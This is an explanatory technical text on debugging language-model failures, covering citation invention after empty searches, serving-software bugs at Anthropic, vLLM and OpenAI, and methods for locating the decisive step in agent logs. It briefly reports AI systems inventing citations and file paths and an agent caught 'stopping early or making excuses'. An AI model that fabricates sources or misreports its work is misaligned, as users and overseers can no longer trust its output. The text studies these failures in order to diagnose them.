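The age of the drug now makes almost no difference. Questions about new drugs looked worse because the search returned nothing for 31% of them, compared with 9% of other questions. But the link between empty searches and failures is only a correlation, since questions with an empty search may also be more obscure or badly worded.

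The developer therefore asks the chatbot each of 100 questions about new drugs twice, once with a relevant article in the prompt and once with a message that the search found nothing. For 36 questions, the chatbot invents a citation only when the search found nothing, and for two, it does so only when given the article. If the search result made no difference, those 38 questions would split about evenly, and the probability of a split this uneven would be less than one in a million.

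In another 100 pairs, the search is always empty and only the drug's name changes. The chatbot fails only with the new drug in 11 pairs and only with the old one in nine. This is no evidence that the drug's age matters, although 100 pairs can't rule out a small effect. "Questions for which the search finds nothing" therefore describes the failures better than "questions about recently approved drugs". If the developer had relied on the description about new drugs and trained the model on more text about them, they would have done nothing about 36 of the 48 failures that followed an empty search.

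Generated inputs need checking too, because an edit can change more than the developer intended. If an image editor adds snow to a photograph of a stop sign, it may also blur the sign, and the developer could blame the snow for errors that the blur caused. As a control, the developer can run the photograph through the same editor without adding snow.

### Why a slice doesn't give the cause

Even a correct description of a slice doesn't explain why the model fails on it. Eyuboglu and colleagues distinguish three common causes, any of which could explain low accuracy on collapsed lungs without a drain. The training data may contain too few such patients, in which case the developer would need to collect more images. It may contain enough of them, but so many collapsed lungs with a drain that the model learned to look for the drain. The developer would then need to weaken the link between drains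 and collapsed lungs. Or the people who labelled the images may have overlooked many untreated cases and marked them as healthy, in which case the developer would need to correct the labels. If the test labels contain the same mistakes, some of the model's apparent errors may be correct diagnoses.

The chatbot's failures on its slice could likewise have several causes. The model may invent citations after an empty search because its instructions require a reference, or because its training rewarded answers that had one. The search may also be at fault. For example, the harness may misspell the names of new drugs in the query, so the search doesn't return articles that exist.

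## Ruling out faults in the software around the model

The software around the model is usually the first place to look for a cause, because faults there are easier to fix. If ordinary code misspells a drug name in a search query, for example, a developer can spot the error in the log, correct it and test the result the same day. Retraining a model takes longer and may change its answers to unrelated questions. The surrounding software includes the harness and the *serving software*, which sends each request to a server, runs the model's arithmetic and samples the tokens. Developers can log what each part does, bypass it, or *roll back* a change by returning to the previous version.

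Faults in this software are easy to mistake for a weak model. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two programs that ran the same model, Google's Gemma 3, on a question about the cost of a takeaway order. Both correctly worked out that the items cost $15, $3 and $2. The reference program then added them up to $20 and, with fees and a tip, reached $29. The other program, vLLM, added 15 + 15 + 15 and ended at $100. This happened because vLLM limited how far back the model could look in the text at every layer, although only some of Gemma 3's layers should have that limit. A user would probably conclude that the model is bad at arithmetic. Accuracy on one benchmark fell by nearly 30%, no error message appeared, and developers spent months on wrong explanations.

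### Where user-reported failures came from

*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) classified 705 failures that users of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families of open-weight models had reported on GitHub by April 2025. It attributed 45.7% of the failures to the environment, mostly software libraries or hardware that didn't work together, and 25.4% to the users' own settings and code.

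Most of the 705 were crashes. The 239 cases of wrong output, such as garbled text or endless repetition, had a different mix of causes.

| Cause | Crashes | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and hardware | 227 (53%) | 69 (29%) |
| Users' settings and code | 104 (24%) | 70 (29%) |
| Damaged files and numerical problems | 46 (11%) | 37 (15%) |
| Defects in the model's software | 35 (8%) | 63 (26%) |
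| Unknown | 19 (4%) | 0 |

Defects in the code that converts text to tokens and back, or that adds the markers between speakers' turns, account for 17% of the wrong outputs but only 2% of the crashes. If a model produces garbled text, a developer should check that code early.

The researchers didn't trace any of the wrong outputs to what a model had learned, but their study couldn't have measured how often that happens, because they excluded failures that arose in pretraining and their list of causes had no category for badly trained weights. The table therefore shows how common each kind of software fault was relative to the others, not how often software causes wrong answers. People who run models themselves also face installation problems that customers of a hosted service don't.

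Many faults in serving software don't cause a crash. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites an analysis of 929 bugs in five serving programs, in which more than 35% of the bugs showed up in other ways, such as wrong outputs or hangs. Gu and colleagues examined 70 resolved silent errors in vLLM and SGLang. About 31% came from the serving engine, 26% from the code or settings that define a particular model, 24% from the kernels that do the arithmetic and 19% from rounding alone.

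### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic in 2025

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. At first, Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three bugs in the company's serving software.

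The first began on 5 August, when the software started sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for inputs of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company shared traffic among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Because the software tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%.

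The second bug came from a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to its TPUs, which are Google's AI processors. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might have an obvious syntax error. The third bug, a compiler fault, could remove the best token from consideration.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests and tried changes on small groups of users first. These checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averages also hide faults that affect few requests. Suppose a model normally fails on 10% of requests, but on 30% of those sent to the wrong server. The calculations below assume an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

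| Comparison | Failure rates | Graded requests needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, before and after 0.8% goes wrong | 10% and 10.16% | about 555,000 |
| All traffic, before and after 16% goes wrong | 10% and 13.2% | about 1,600 |
| Correct servers and wrong servers | 10% and 30% | about 60 |

A developer who records which server handled each request could therefore find the fault with a small sample, even in the first week.

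The overlap made diagnosis harder because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. Willison (2025) quotes an early notice in which Anthropic blamed a new version of its serving software for degrading the model Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and said it had rolled that version back. The routing error and the compiler fault were still active. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with the change in traffic sharing, which seemed too ordinary to matter. It deployed a routing fix on 4 September.

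### How an earlier workaround hid the compiler fault

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. Anthropic's models are too large for one TPU, so the software calculates token probabilities on many chips and then finds the most probable tokens across all of them.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared when the temperature was zero. The model calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits because they ran faster that way. As a result, steps could differ on which token was most probable. In a simplified example, one step might calculate the highest probability as 0.3004, while the next rounds it to 0.300 and keeps only tokens that reach 0.3004, so the top token is dropped. Engineers added a patch that worked around the problem at temperature zero.

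In August 2025 they reproduced the disagreement in a small program and traced it to a compiler setting that allows extra precision. On 26 August they deployed new sampling code that dealt with it and removed the December patch, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the patch had also been hiding a second fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. This method should have made mistakes only among the least likely candidates, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

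This fault was hard to isolate because its appearance depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The engineers eventually reproduced the fault in a short program that ran the operation alone and gave correct results on an ordinary processor but wrong ones on a TPU. This *reproducer* involved no model, prompt or random sampling, which ruled out all three as the cause, and the compiler's developers could run it themselves. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which by then reduced speed much less than it once had.

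Rolling back the August code removed the symptoms, even though the defect was older and lay elsewhere. A change that makes failures appear may only have exposed an existing fault. A rollback can also be sensible without a diagnosis. Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault on its Haiku 3.5 model and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code for both. The Sonnet 4 rollback was a precaution, so it is not evidence that the fault had affected that model.

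### Claude Code in spring 2026

In the second episode, the servers and the model's weights were sound. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes in its coding agent Claude Code and two related products.

The first was deliberate. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default *reasoning effort*, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen, and in the company's tests medium effort was only slightly worse and much faster. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and most of them left the setting at its default. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

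The second was a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new request, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic changed the program to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away, to reduce the processing needed to resume the session. Instead, the program deleted old reasoning with every request for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the program from reusing stored results of earlier processing, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. A developer who investigated the forgetfulness and the usage limits separately would have missed a clue that they might share a cause.

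The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and Anthropic's own everyday use. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was given all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

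The third change was an instruction, added to the system prompt on 16 April, that told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran more *ablations*, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and used a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

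A drop of that size is easy to miss. If the share of tasks solved fell from 60% to 57%, a developer would need about 4,200 independent runs of each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting it. Running both prompts on the same tasks can reduce that number. Testing many lines on many evaluations will also produce some drops by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared in both models, although Anthropic doesn't give the number of lines or runs.

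Removing one line at a time can also miss instructions that seem harmless on their own but do damage together. Anthropic attributes the harm to this instruction combined with other changes to the prompt. The developer can test for such combinations by restoring the whole earlier prompt and then adding the new lines back, singly and in pairs.

### What 6,852 session files could and couldn't show

Before Anthropic published these findings, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, complained on GitHub that Claude had become "unusable for complex engineering tasks". *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how widely the complaint spread. The user benvanik (2026) posted the full analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, which Claude wrote from the logs. It covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls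 from one user's projects between 30 January and 1 April.

It documents a large change in behaviour. In early February, the agent read 6.6 files for every edit it made, but by mid-March it read only 2.0. The share of edits made to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6% to 34%, and the user interrupted it more than six times as often per tool call. Because several measures worsened, a few memorable bad sessions can't explain the pattern.

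Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The 6,852 files all come from one user's work, so they aren't independent cases. The percentages imply only about 1,200 edits in the good period, compared with about 15,000 in the bad one. The analysis also reports that a script caught the agent stopping early or making excuses 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the user wrote the script in response to such incidents, so earlier ones may simply not have been counted.

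According to the analysis, quality fell because the model reasoned less, and the decline "correlates precisely" with the rollout of a feature that hid the reasoning from users. More than half of the reasoning was hidden by 8 March, the day someone had independently reported worse quality. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that the feature changed only the display, not how much the model reasoned.

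The analysis's own figures support Cherny on this point. It estimated the length of hidden reasoning from a code attached to each block. While the reasoning text was still visible, that code had correlated closely with its length.

| Period | Reasoning hidden | Estimated median length | Reads per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 0% | 2,200 characters | 6.3 |
| Late February | 0% | 720 characters | 3.2 |
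| Start of March | 0% to 1.5% | 560 characters | 2.5 |
| From mid-March | 100% | 600 characters | 1.6 to 2.0 |

Hiding the reasoning does not appear to have shortened it. Most of the drop in length came weeks before the reasoning was hidden in March, and the length barely changed once all of it was hidden.

The causes that Anthropic later reported don't explain the February decline either, because the earliest of them dates from 4 March. Cherny pointed to 9 February, when the company released Opus 4.6 and began to let the model decide how long to reason. The user's work was also changing, from one to three sessions at a time in February to five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. New kinds of task may call for fewer reads per edit. So much changed in the same weeks that it's impossible to tell from timing alone which change mattered.

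An experiment could have separated some of the possible causes, because users could switch off the hiding of reasoning, the variable reasoning length and the medium effort level independently. Someone with a set of saved tasks could have run each task many times, changing one setting at a time, and compared the number of reads per edit.

Cherny later read five transcripts from another user and found that the turns with invented details contained no reasoning, although the effort was set to high. Cherny suspected the variable reasoning length and suggested switching it off. One user then reported a huge improvement, but the user who had sent the transcripts still got poor results. These two reports and five transcripts chosen for their failures were not enough to establish whether variable reasoning length was the cause.

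InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match the causes Anthropic found, though the company's account doesn't verify every claim. The general suspicion was partly right, since lower effort and deleted reasoning both left the model with less reasoning to work from. It was a mistake to name a specific cause because its dates fitted, but it is also a mistake to dismiss a well-documented change in behaviour because the proposed explanation is wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

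### Comparing with a known good configuration

The most informative comparison keeps the weights, input and settings the same and changes only the software. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes such a test of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. In about 4,000 test requests, the model made 1,286 successful tool calls on Moonshot's service but only 218 on vLLM.

The engineer then built the prompt text separately and sent it to a lower-level interface, instead of letting vLLM turn the conversation into a prompt. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in the step they had skipped. vLLM had left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model had continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. Two smaller faults remained. An empty message appeared in the prompt as a fragment of code, and vLLM rejected tool calls whose labels differed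 slightly from the expected format.

Correcting the prompt raised the number of successful calls to about 1,000. In many of the remaining failures, the model mistakenly called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's service blocks such calls with extra software that vLLM lacked. A known good configuration may therefore work well partly because it hides the model's errors, so a developer should find out what extra software it includes before blaming every difference on the software under test.

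Sampling settings need the same check. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong settings caused a significant share of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported for an earlier Kimi model. Moonshot now publishes tests that compare other companies' deployments with its own. Some of them require long mathematics answers, which reveal errors too small to show up in short ones.

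If the developer can see the activations, they can compare the two programs stage by stage. Gu and colleagues built a tool that does this with the help of a language model, which matches up corresponding parts of the two programs. Correct programs also differ slightly because of rounding, so the tool calculates

error ratio = ‖target − exact‖ / ‖reference − exact‖

where "target" is the output of one part of the suspect program, "reference" is the trusted program's output at the same low precision, "exact" is the trusted program's output at full precision, and ‖ ‖ measures the size of a difference. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If the reference is off by 0.02 and the target by 0.021, the ratio is 1.05, which is normal rounding. If the target is off by 0.2, the ratio is 10. The tool looks for the first part at which the ratio rises above 1.5 and stays high.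 In the researchers' tests, about 99% of the correct parts scored below 1.41, and every faulty part scored above 3.

On 17 known bugs, the tool listed the faulty part among its three candidates 80% of the time on the first attempt, and each case cost about $30. It also located four bugs that developers hadn't yet explained. It needs a trusted program and a difference that recurs, so it wouldn't suit a fault like Anthropic's routing error, where each server may do its arithmetic correctly.

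### Lining up reports with changes, platforms and versions

When there is no trusted configuration to compare with, or the comparison finds nothing, the developer can plot failures by date next to a list of every change. The list should include changes that seem irrelevant, since a routine traffic adjustment and a new way of displaying reasoning both contributed to failures at Anthropic. A match in dates makes a change worth testing but doesn't show that it caused the failures.

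Small daily measurements can mislead. In January 2026, an outside benchmark ran Claude Code on 50 tasks once a day. If the agent solves half of them, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so a bad day or two is weak evidence of a fault. A researcher who had helped create the underlying test recommended 300 tasks and five to ten runs a day. But Thariq, from the Claude Code team, confirmed that a harness change on 26 January had caused a real problem that week and that the team had rolled it back on 28 January.

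The developer should also split the failures by model, software version, server type and platform. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this after complaints about Codex, its coding agent. The team linked each user's report to the hardware that had handled the conversation, and ran evaluations on every type of hardware and each recent version of the program. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn pieces of code on or off, to leave fewer combinations to check.

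The team found no single large cause. Some older hardware did slightly worse, so they retired it. A bug in the sampling code made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Anthropic's users had seen much the same symptom from a different fault, so a symptom that points to the sampling code doesn't identify the bug. Part of the decline came from how people used Codex, because more sessions had grown so long that Codex had to replace the conversation with a summary, and performance fell with each summary.

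### Rolling back one change at a time

To test a suspect change, the developer undoes it, leaves everything else alone and reruns the failing cases on both versions. If they undo five changes together and the failures stop, users benefit but the cause is still unknown. During a serious incident, the developer can reasonably undo every suspect change at once, then reintroduce them one by one on a test system.

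When many changes could have caused a fault, *bisection* saves time. The developer tests the version halfway between the last good one and the first bad one. If it fails, the change responsible came no later than that version; if it works, the change came later. Each test halves the number of possible changes, so searching 64 changes takes only six tests.

For a learned model, each of those tests has to measure a failure rate. Suppose good versions fail in 5% of runs and bad ones in 20%. A developer who runs each version 50 times and calls it bad if it fails six or more times will misjudge about 4% of good versions and 5% of bad ones. The chance of getting all six tests right is then about 75% to 80%. With 100 runs and a threshold of 12 failures, it is at least 92%.

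Bisection also assumes that a single change is responsible. A version from mid-August 2025 would have had the routing error but not the other two bugs, so "good" and "bad" would have had no clear meaning. The developer can avoid this by separating the failures by symptom and platform, then running a search for each group.

After a rollback, the developer should check that it took effect by reading the prompt the program actually sends, which is better evidence than the release notes. InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who reported that Claude Code's prompt still contained the instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced their removal.

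Finally, the developer can run the failing case in the trusted program with the same tokens and sampling settings. If it fails there about as often, the serving software is probably not the cause. Both programs received the prompt that the harness built, so the fault may still be in that prompt. Editing it is much quicker than searching the training data or the weights.

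## Finding the step at which an AI agent went wrong

An agent can fail because of one bad decision early in a long task, even when the software around it works correctly. The developer can look for that decision in the trajectory, the agent's log of the task. *Failure attribution* means identifying the step whose error caused the task to fail, or the agent responsible if several work together.

### What a trajectory records

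In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) describe a trajectory as a log that contains, for each step, the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it carried out, and what the environment returned. They compare this log to the execution traces that programmers use for debugging.

A trajectory shows less about causes than a stack trace does. In a stack trace, each function called the next, so the entries form a chain that leads to the crash. A trajectory contains every step, including those unrelated to the failure, and shows only their order. It may also contain no sign of trouble. In tests for *MAESTRO* (2026), about 75% of failures in multi-agent systems produced no explicit error, only a plausible but unusable answer. Huo and colleagues warn that a wrong decision at step 7 may not become visible until step 50.

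The developer should also check that the log matches what the model received, since a harness bug like the one in Claude Code can delete part of the agent's history.

### Defining the decisive error

Suppose an agent has to refund a customer for a late delivery. The refund is 10% of the price for each day of delay under the company's 2026 policy, up from 5% under the 2024 policy.

| Step | What the agent does | Result |
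|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the request | An order arrived late |
| 2 | Searches for the refund policy | Finds the 2024 and 2026 versions |
| 3 | Opens the 2024 version | 5% per day |
| 4 | Looks up the order | $200, promised for 1 June |
| 5 | Looks up the delivery | Arrived on 5 June |
| 6 | Counts the delay | 4 days |
| 7 | Calculates the refund | 4 × 5% × $200 = $40 |
| 8 | Checks for earlier refunds | None |
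| 9 | Submits a refund of $40 | Error: amount doesn't match current policy |
| 10 | Tells the customer it can't pay a refund | The task fails |

The visible error comes at step 9, but the agent went wrong at step 3. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the *decisive error* as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. For a mistake by agent i at step t, let τ(i,t) be the trajectory that results from replacing that action with a correct one, keeping all earlier steps and adjusting the later ones to fit. Then

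Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0, and otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0

(i\*, t\*) = the pair with Δ(i,t) = 1 that has the smallest t

If the agent opens the 2026 policy at step 3, it calculates a refund of $80 and the tool accepts it, so Δ is 1 for step 3. The agent could also correct a later step, for example by rereading the policy at step 10 and submitting the refund again, but step 3 is decisive because it comes first. The definition covers only mistakes, so step 2 doesn't count, even though a different search might have returned only the 2026 policy and saved the task.

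The definition depends on what would have happened after a correction, which the log does not record. A developer can estimate that outcome by reading the log or test it by running the agent again with the correction.

### Asking a model to read the log

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Some came from teams of agents that an algorithm had assembled, and their logs had at most ten steps. The others came from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system whose logs had up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log.

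The researchers then tried three ways of using a language model to find the mistakes. The model could read the whole log at once, read it step by step and stop at the first mistake, or do a binary search, repeatedly judging which half of the remaining log contains the mistake.

On the hand-crafted logs, GPT-4o did poorly when it wasn't given the correct answer to the task. When it read the whole log at once, it identified the right agent 53% of the time but the right step only 3.5% of the time, slightly less often than random guessing (4.2%). When it read step by step, it got 33% of agents and 8.8% of steps right. When it searched by repeatedly halving the log, it got 36% of agents and 6.9% of steps right. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

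A model that reads the whole log can compare the agents but may lose track of details, while one that reads step by step may stop at a harmless mistake. A model that searches by halves never returns to a half it has rejected, so in the refund example it misses the mistake in the first half if it sees the error message at step 9 and chooses the second.

The methods worked better for finding patterns across many logs. All three correctly identified the agent in Magentic-One that made decisive errors most often, which could help a developer decide which agent to improve. The prompt was also part of the problem. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) numbered the steps and added a short version of the human annotators' guidance. This raised GPT-4o's step accuracy on the hand-crafted logs from 6% to 24% when the model was given the whole log and the correct answer.

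### Checking each step against constraints

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the model more evidence before it chooses a step. The system generates constraints from the tools' specifications, any written policy and the log so far. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a test that the step must pass. For the refund agent, a constraint might apply whenever the agent opens a policy and require that policy to be the newest version in the search results. Ordinary code checks some constraints and a language model checks the rest. A judge model then receives the list of violations, with the evidence for each, and selects the critical step.

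With GPT-5 as the judge, the violations raised step accuracy from 30% to 43% on 39 failed customer service tasks. On 44 logs from Magentic-One, the best combination of settings raised it only from 33% to 36%, a gain of fewer than two logs. A cheaper version of the system, which generates all the constraints at once, cost $0.18 per log, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

A real violation can still mislead the judge. In one log, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and based the rest of its plan on that assumption. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked a request at step 51, long after the mistake.

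### Following errors from step to step

Other methods try to work out which steps depended on which. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first has a model describe how the task should go, based on the task, the agents, their tools and the wrong final answer. The model doesn't see the intermediate steps at this stage, so the agent's reasoning can't bias it towards accepting a mistake. FALAT then looks for suspicious steps and labels the relation between each pair. The later step may build on the earlier one, repeat it, correct it, be unrelated to it or introduce a new error, or the earlier step may lead nowhere.

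In the refund example, step 7 builds on the wrong rate from step 3, so FALAT should trace the error back to step 3. Step 8 doesn't depend on the rate, so the system eliminates it. The system keeps up to three candidates, asks the model whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed, and then compares the step it selects with the two steps on either side.

On the 58 hand-crafted logs, FALAT did best with the model DeepSeek V3.2, identifying the labelled step 29.1% of the time. CHIEF, an earlier method, reached at most 17.0% with any of the three models tested, and 10.3% with DeepSeek V3.2. FALAT came within five steps of the label in 43% to 53% of logs, depending on the model, which could save a developer much of the reading in a log of 100 steps.

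*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents DeFA, a method that builds a graph of how information passes between steps and traces how errors spread through it. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, a second agent used the table to compare two rankings, but it left out *Demon Slayer* and counted the film below it instead, so step 19 gave the wrong count. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error, since the information was correct until that step.

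### Learning from failed runs without step labels

Companies often know which runs failed but rarely have the time to label the decisive steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAP, a method that uses a collection of failed runs without such labels. SOAP feeds each log to an open-weight model and averages the model's activations over each step. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so the activation patterns that recur across the collection mainly reflect normal behaviour. SOAP gives a step a high error score if its activations only weakly match a chosen set of these patterns.

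The strangest step may be a consequence of the mistake. After a wrong tool call, for example, an agent may make several odd attempts to recover. SOAP therefore uses the model's *attention*, which determines how much it draws on earlier text while processing later text, and calculates

adjusted score = S + γ × B

where S is the step's own score, B is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much each draws on this one, and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.8, and steps 3 and 9 of the refund log have scores of 3 and 4. If B is 3 for step 3, its adjusted score is 5.4. Only step 10 follows step 9, and if step 10 has a score of 1, the adjusted score for step 9 is 4.8. SOAP would then select step 3.

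With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, SOAP found the labelled step in 47.6% of the algorithm-generated logs in Who&When and 34.5% of the hand-crafted ones. SOAP still needed some labels, because the researchers used a fifth of the labelled logs to choose its settings. They tested it on half of each set, which left only 29 hand-crafted logs. Ten correct answers out of 29 give an exact 95% confidence interval of 18% to 54%, so the result doesn't show that SOAP is better than FALAT.

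### How accurate the methods are now

Deng and colleagues compared eight methods using the same recent models. They used all of Who&When and part of a newer dataset, Who&When Pro. These are some of the results with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model:

| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: step | Pro: agent | Pro: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 62.5% | 17.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
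| Search by halves | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.7% | 64.3% |
| AgentRx | 59.8% | 38.6% | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

With the two other models tested, DeFA's step accuracy on Who&When was 48.9% and 50.0%.

Even the simplest methods did well on Who&When Pro, probably because of how its creators made the failures. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, they inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. They therefore know which step caused the failure, but an inserted error may stand out from the steps around it more than a natural one would. The official scoring also accepts several answers for some logs. A developer diagnosing a natural failure can expect accuracy closer to the Who&When figures, although some of that dataset's labels are doubtful.

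### Whether there is only one decisive step

The three experts who labelled Who&When were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own answers. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators who worked separately had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step. They later agreed on one answer for each log, but other answers may also have been reasonable.

Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 Who&When logs and considered the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents were both at fault. For instance, one told another to click on a control that didn't exist, and the second clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear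 cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so part of its apparent inaccuracy may come from the labels.

Researchers also differ on which step to identify. Barke and colleagues look for the first failure from which the agents never recover. In one log, the agents recovered from the error labelled in Who&When by handing the work to a different agent, and failed only after an agent invented a file path at a later step. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) labels an instruction as the root step if it already contains the error and the recipient carries it out. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs its judge to prefer the earliest of several similar candidates. These conventions make labels more consistent, but they don't show that the other candidates are wrong. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) avoids the choice by labelling every step that contributed to the failure.

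Sometimes correcting one step is not enough. Suppose the refund agent had also miscounted the delay as three days. If it used the right policy but repeated the miscount, it would request $60 and the tool would still reject the request. Rafi and colleagues therefore define the target more generally as the smallest set of steps whose correction would make the task succeed, but they tested FALAT only on logs with one labelled step.

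The decisive step also isn't always the best place for a repair. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that the main problem is often that agents don't correct a mistake after receiving better information. If the refund agent reread the current policy whenever the tool rejected an amount, it could recover from opening the wrong version and from many other mistakes.

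### Editing the suspected step and running the agent again

Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, tests a diagnosis by changing the run. It divides a failed log into attempts, each of which begins when the agents make a new plan. For each attempt, a model names a suspected step and writes a correction, which can be a new plan or a clearer instruction to an agent. DoVer restores the saved state just before that step, inserts the correction and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each correction.

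DoVer calls a diagnosis validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. If fewer succeed, it checks whether the agents followed the correction and how many milestones toward a solution they reached. The diagnosis is partially validated if at least two runs followed the correction and made clear progress, and refuted if at least two followed it without clear progress. In all other cases, the result is inconclusive.

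The researchers tested DoVer on Magentic-One with questions from AssistantBench and GAIA, which require web searches and other tools, and on a second system with mathematics problems from GSMPlus.

| Tasks | Corrected attempts | Runs that succeeded | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
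| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

Many results were inconclusive because the agents couldn't carry out the correction. In one run, DoVer's correction was for the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen. These failures helped the researchers find abilities the agents lacked. After they added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer solved three previously inconclusive cases.

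A validated diagnosis shows that the correction was sufficient, but not that the original step was wrong, because a new plan may simply avoid the problem. A refuted diagnosis can still be right if the correction was badly written.

### When reruns vary

An agent may succeed on a second try without any correction. Ma and colleagues ran each correction three times to reduce the effect of chance, but their main results don't include reruns from the same point with the original message. If an agent succeeded in 30% of such reruns, a useless correction would pass DoVer's test 22% of the time. In a session with four useless corrections, at least one would pass 62% of the time if the results were independent. The GSMPlus failures came from a first run over 2,400 problems, so some of the 49% success rate may be due to the second try.

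The size of this effect depends on the tasks. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites Luan and colleagues' dataset of failed runs, in which unguided reruns repaired only 6.9% of failures. At a 7% success rate, a useless correction would pass DoVer's test only 1.4% of the time.

Canale and Soulis include the missing comparison in their test. A model reads the log of a failed run, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the exact state before that step and let the agent continue five times with the replacement and five times with its original action. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action. If four runs succeed with the replacement and one with the original action, the diagnosis scores 60 percentage points.

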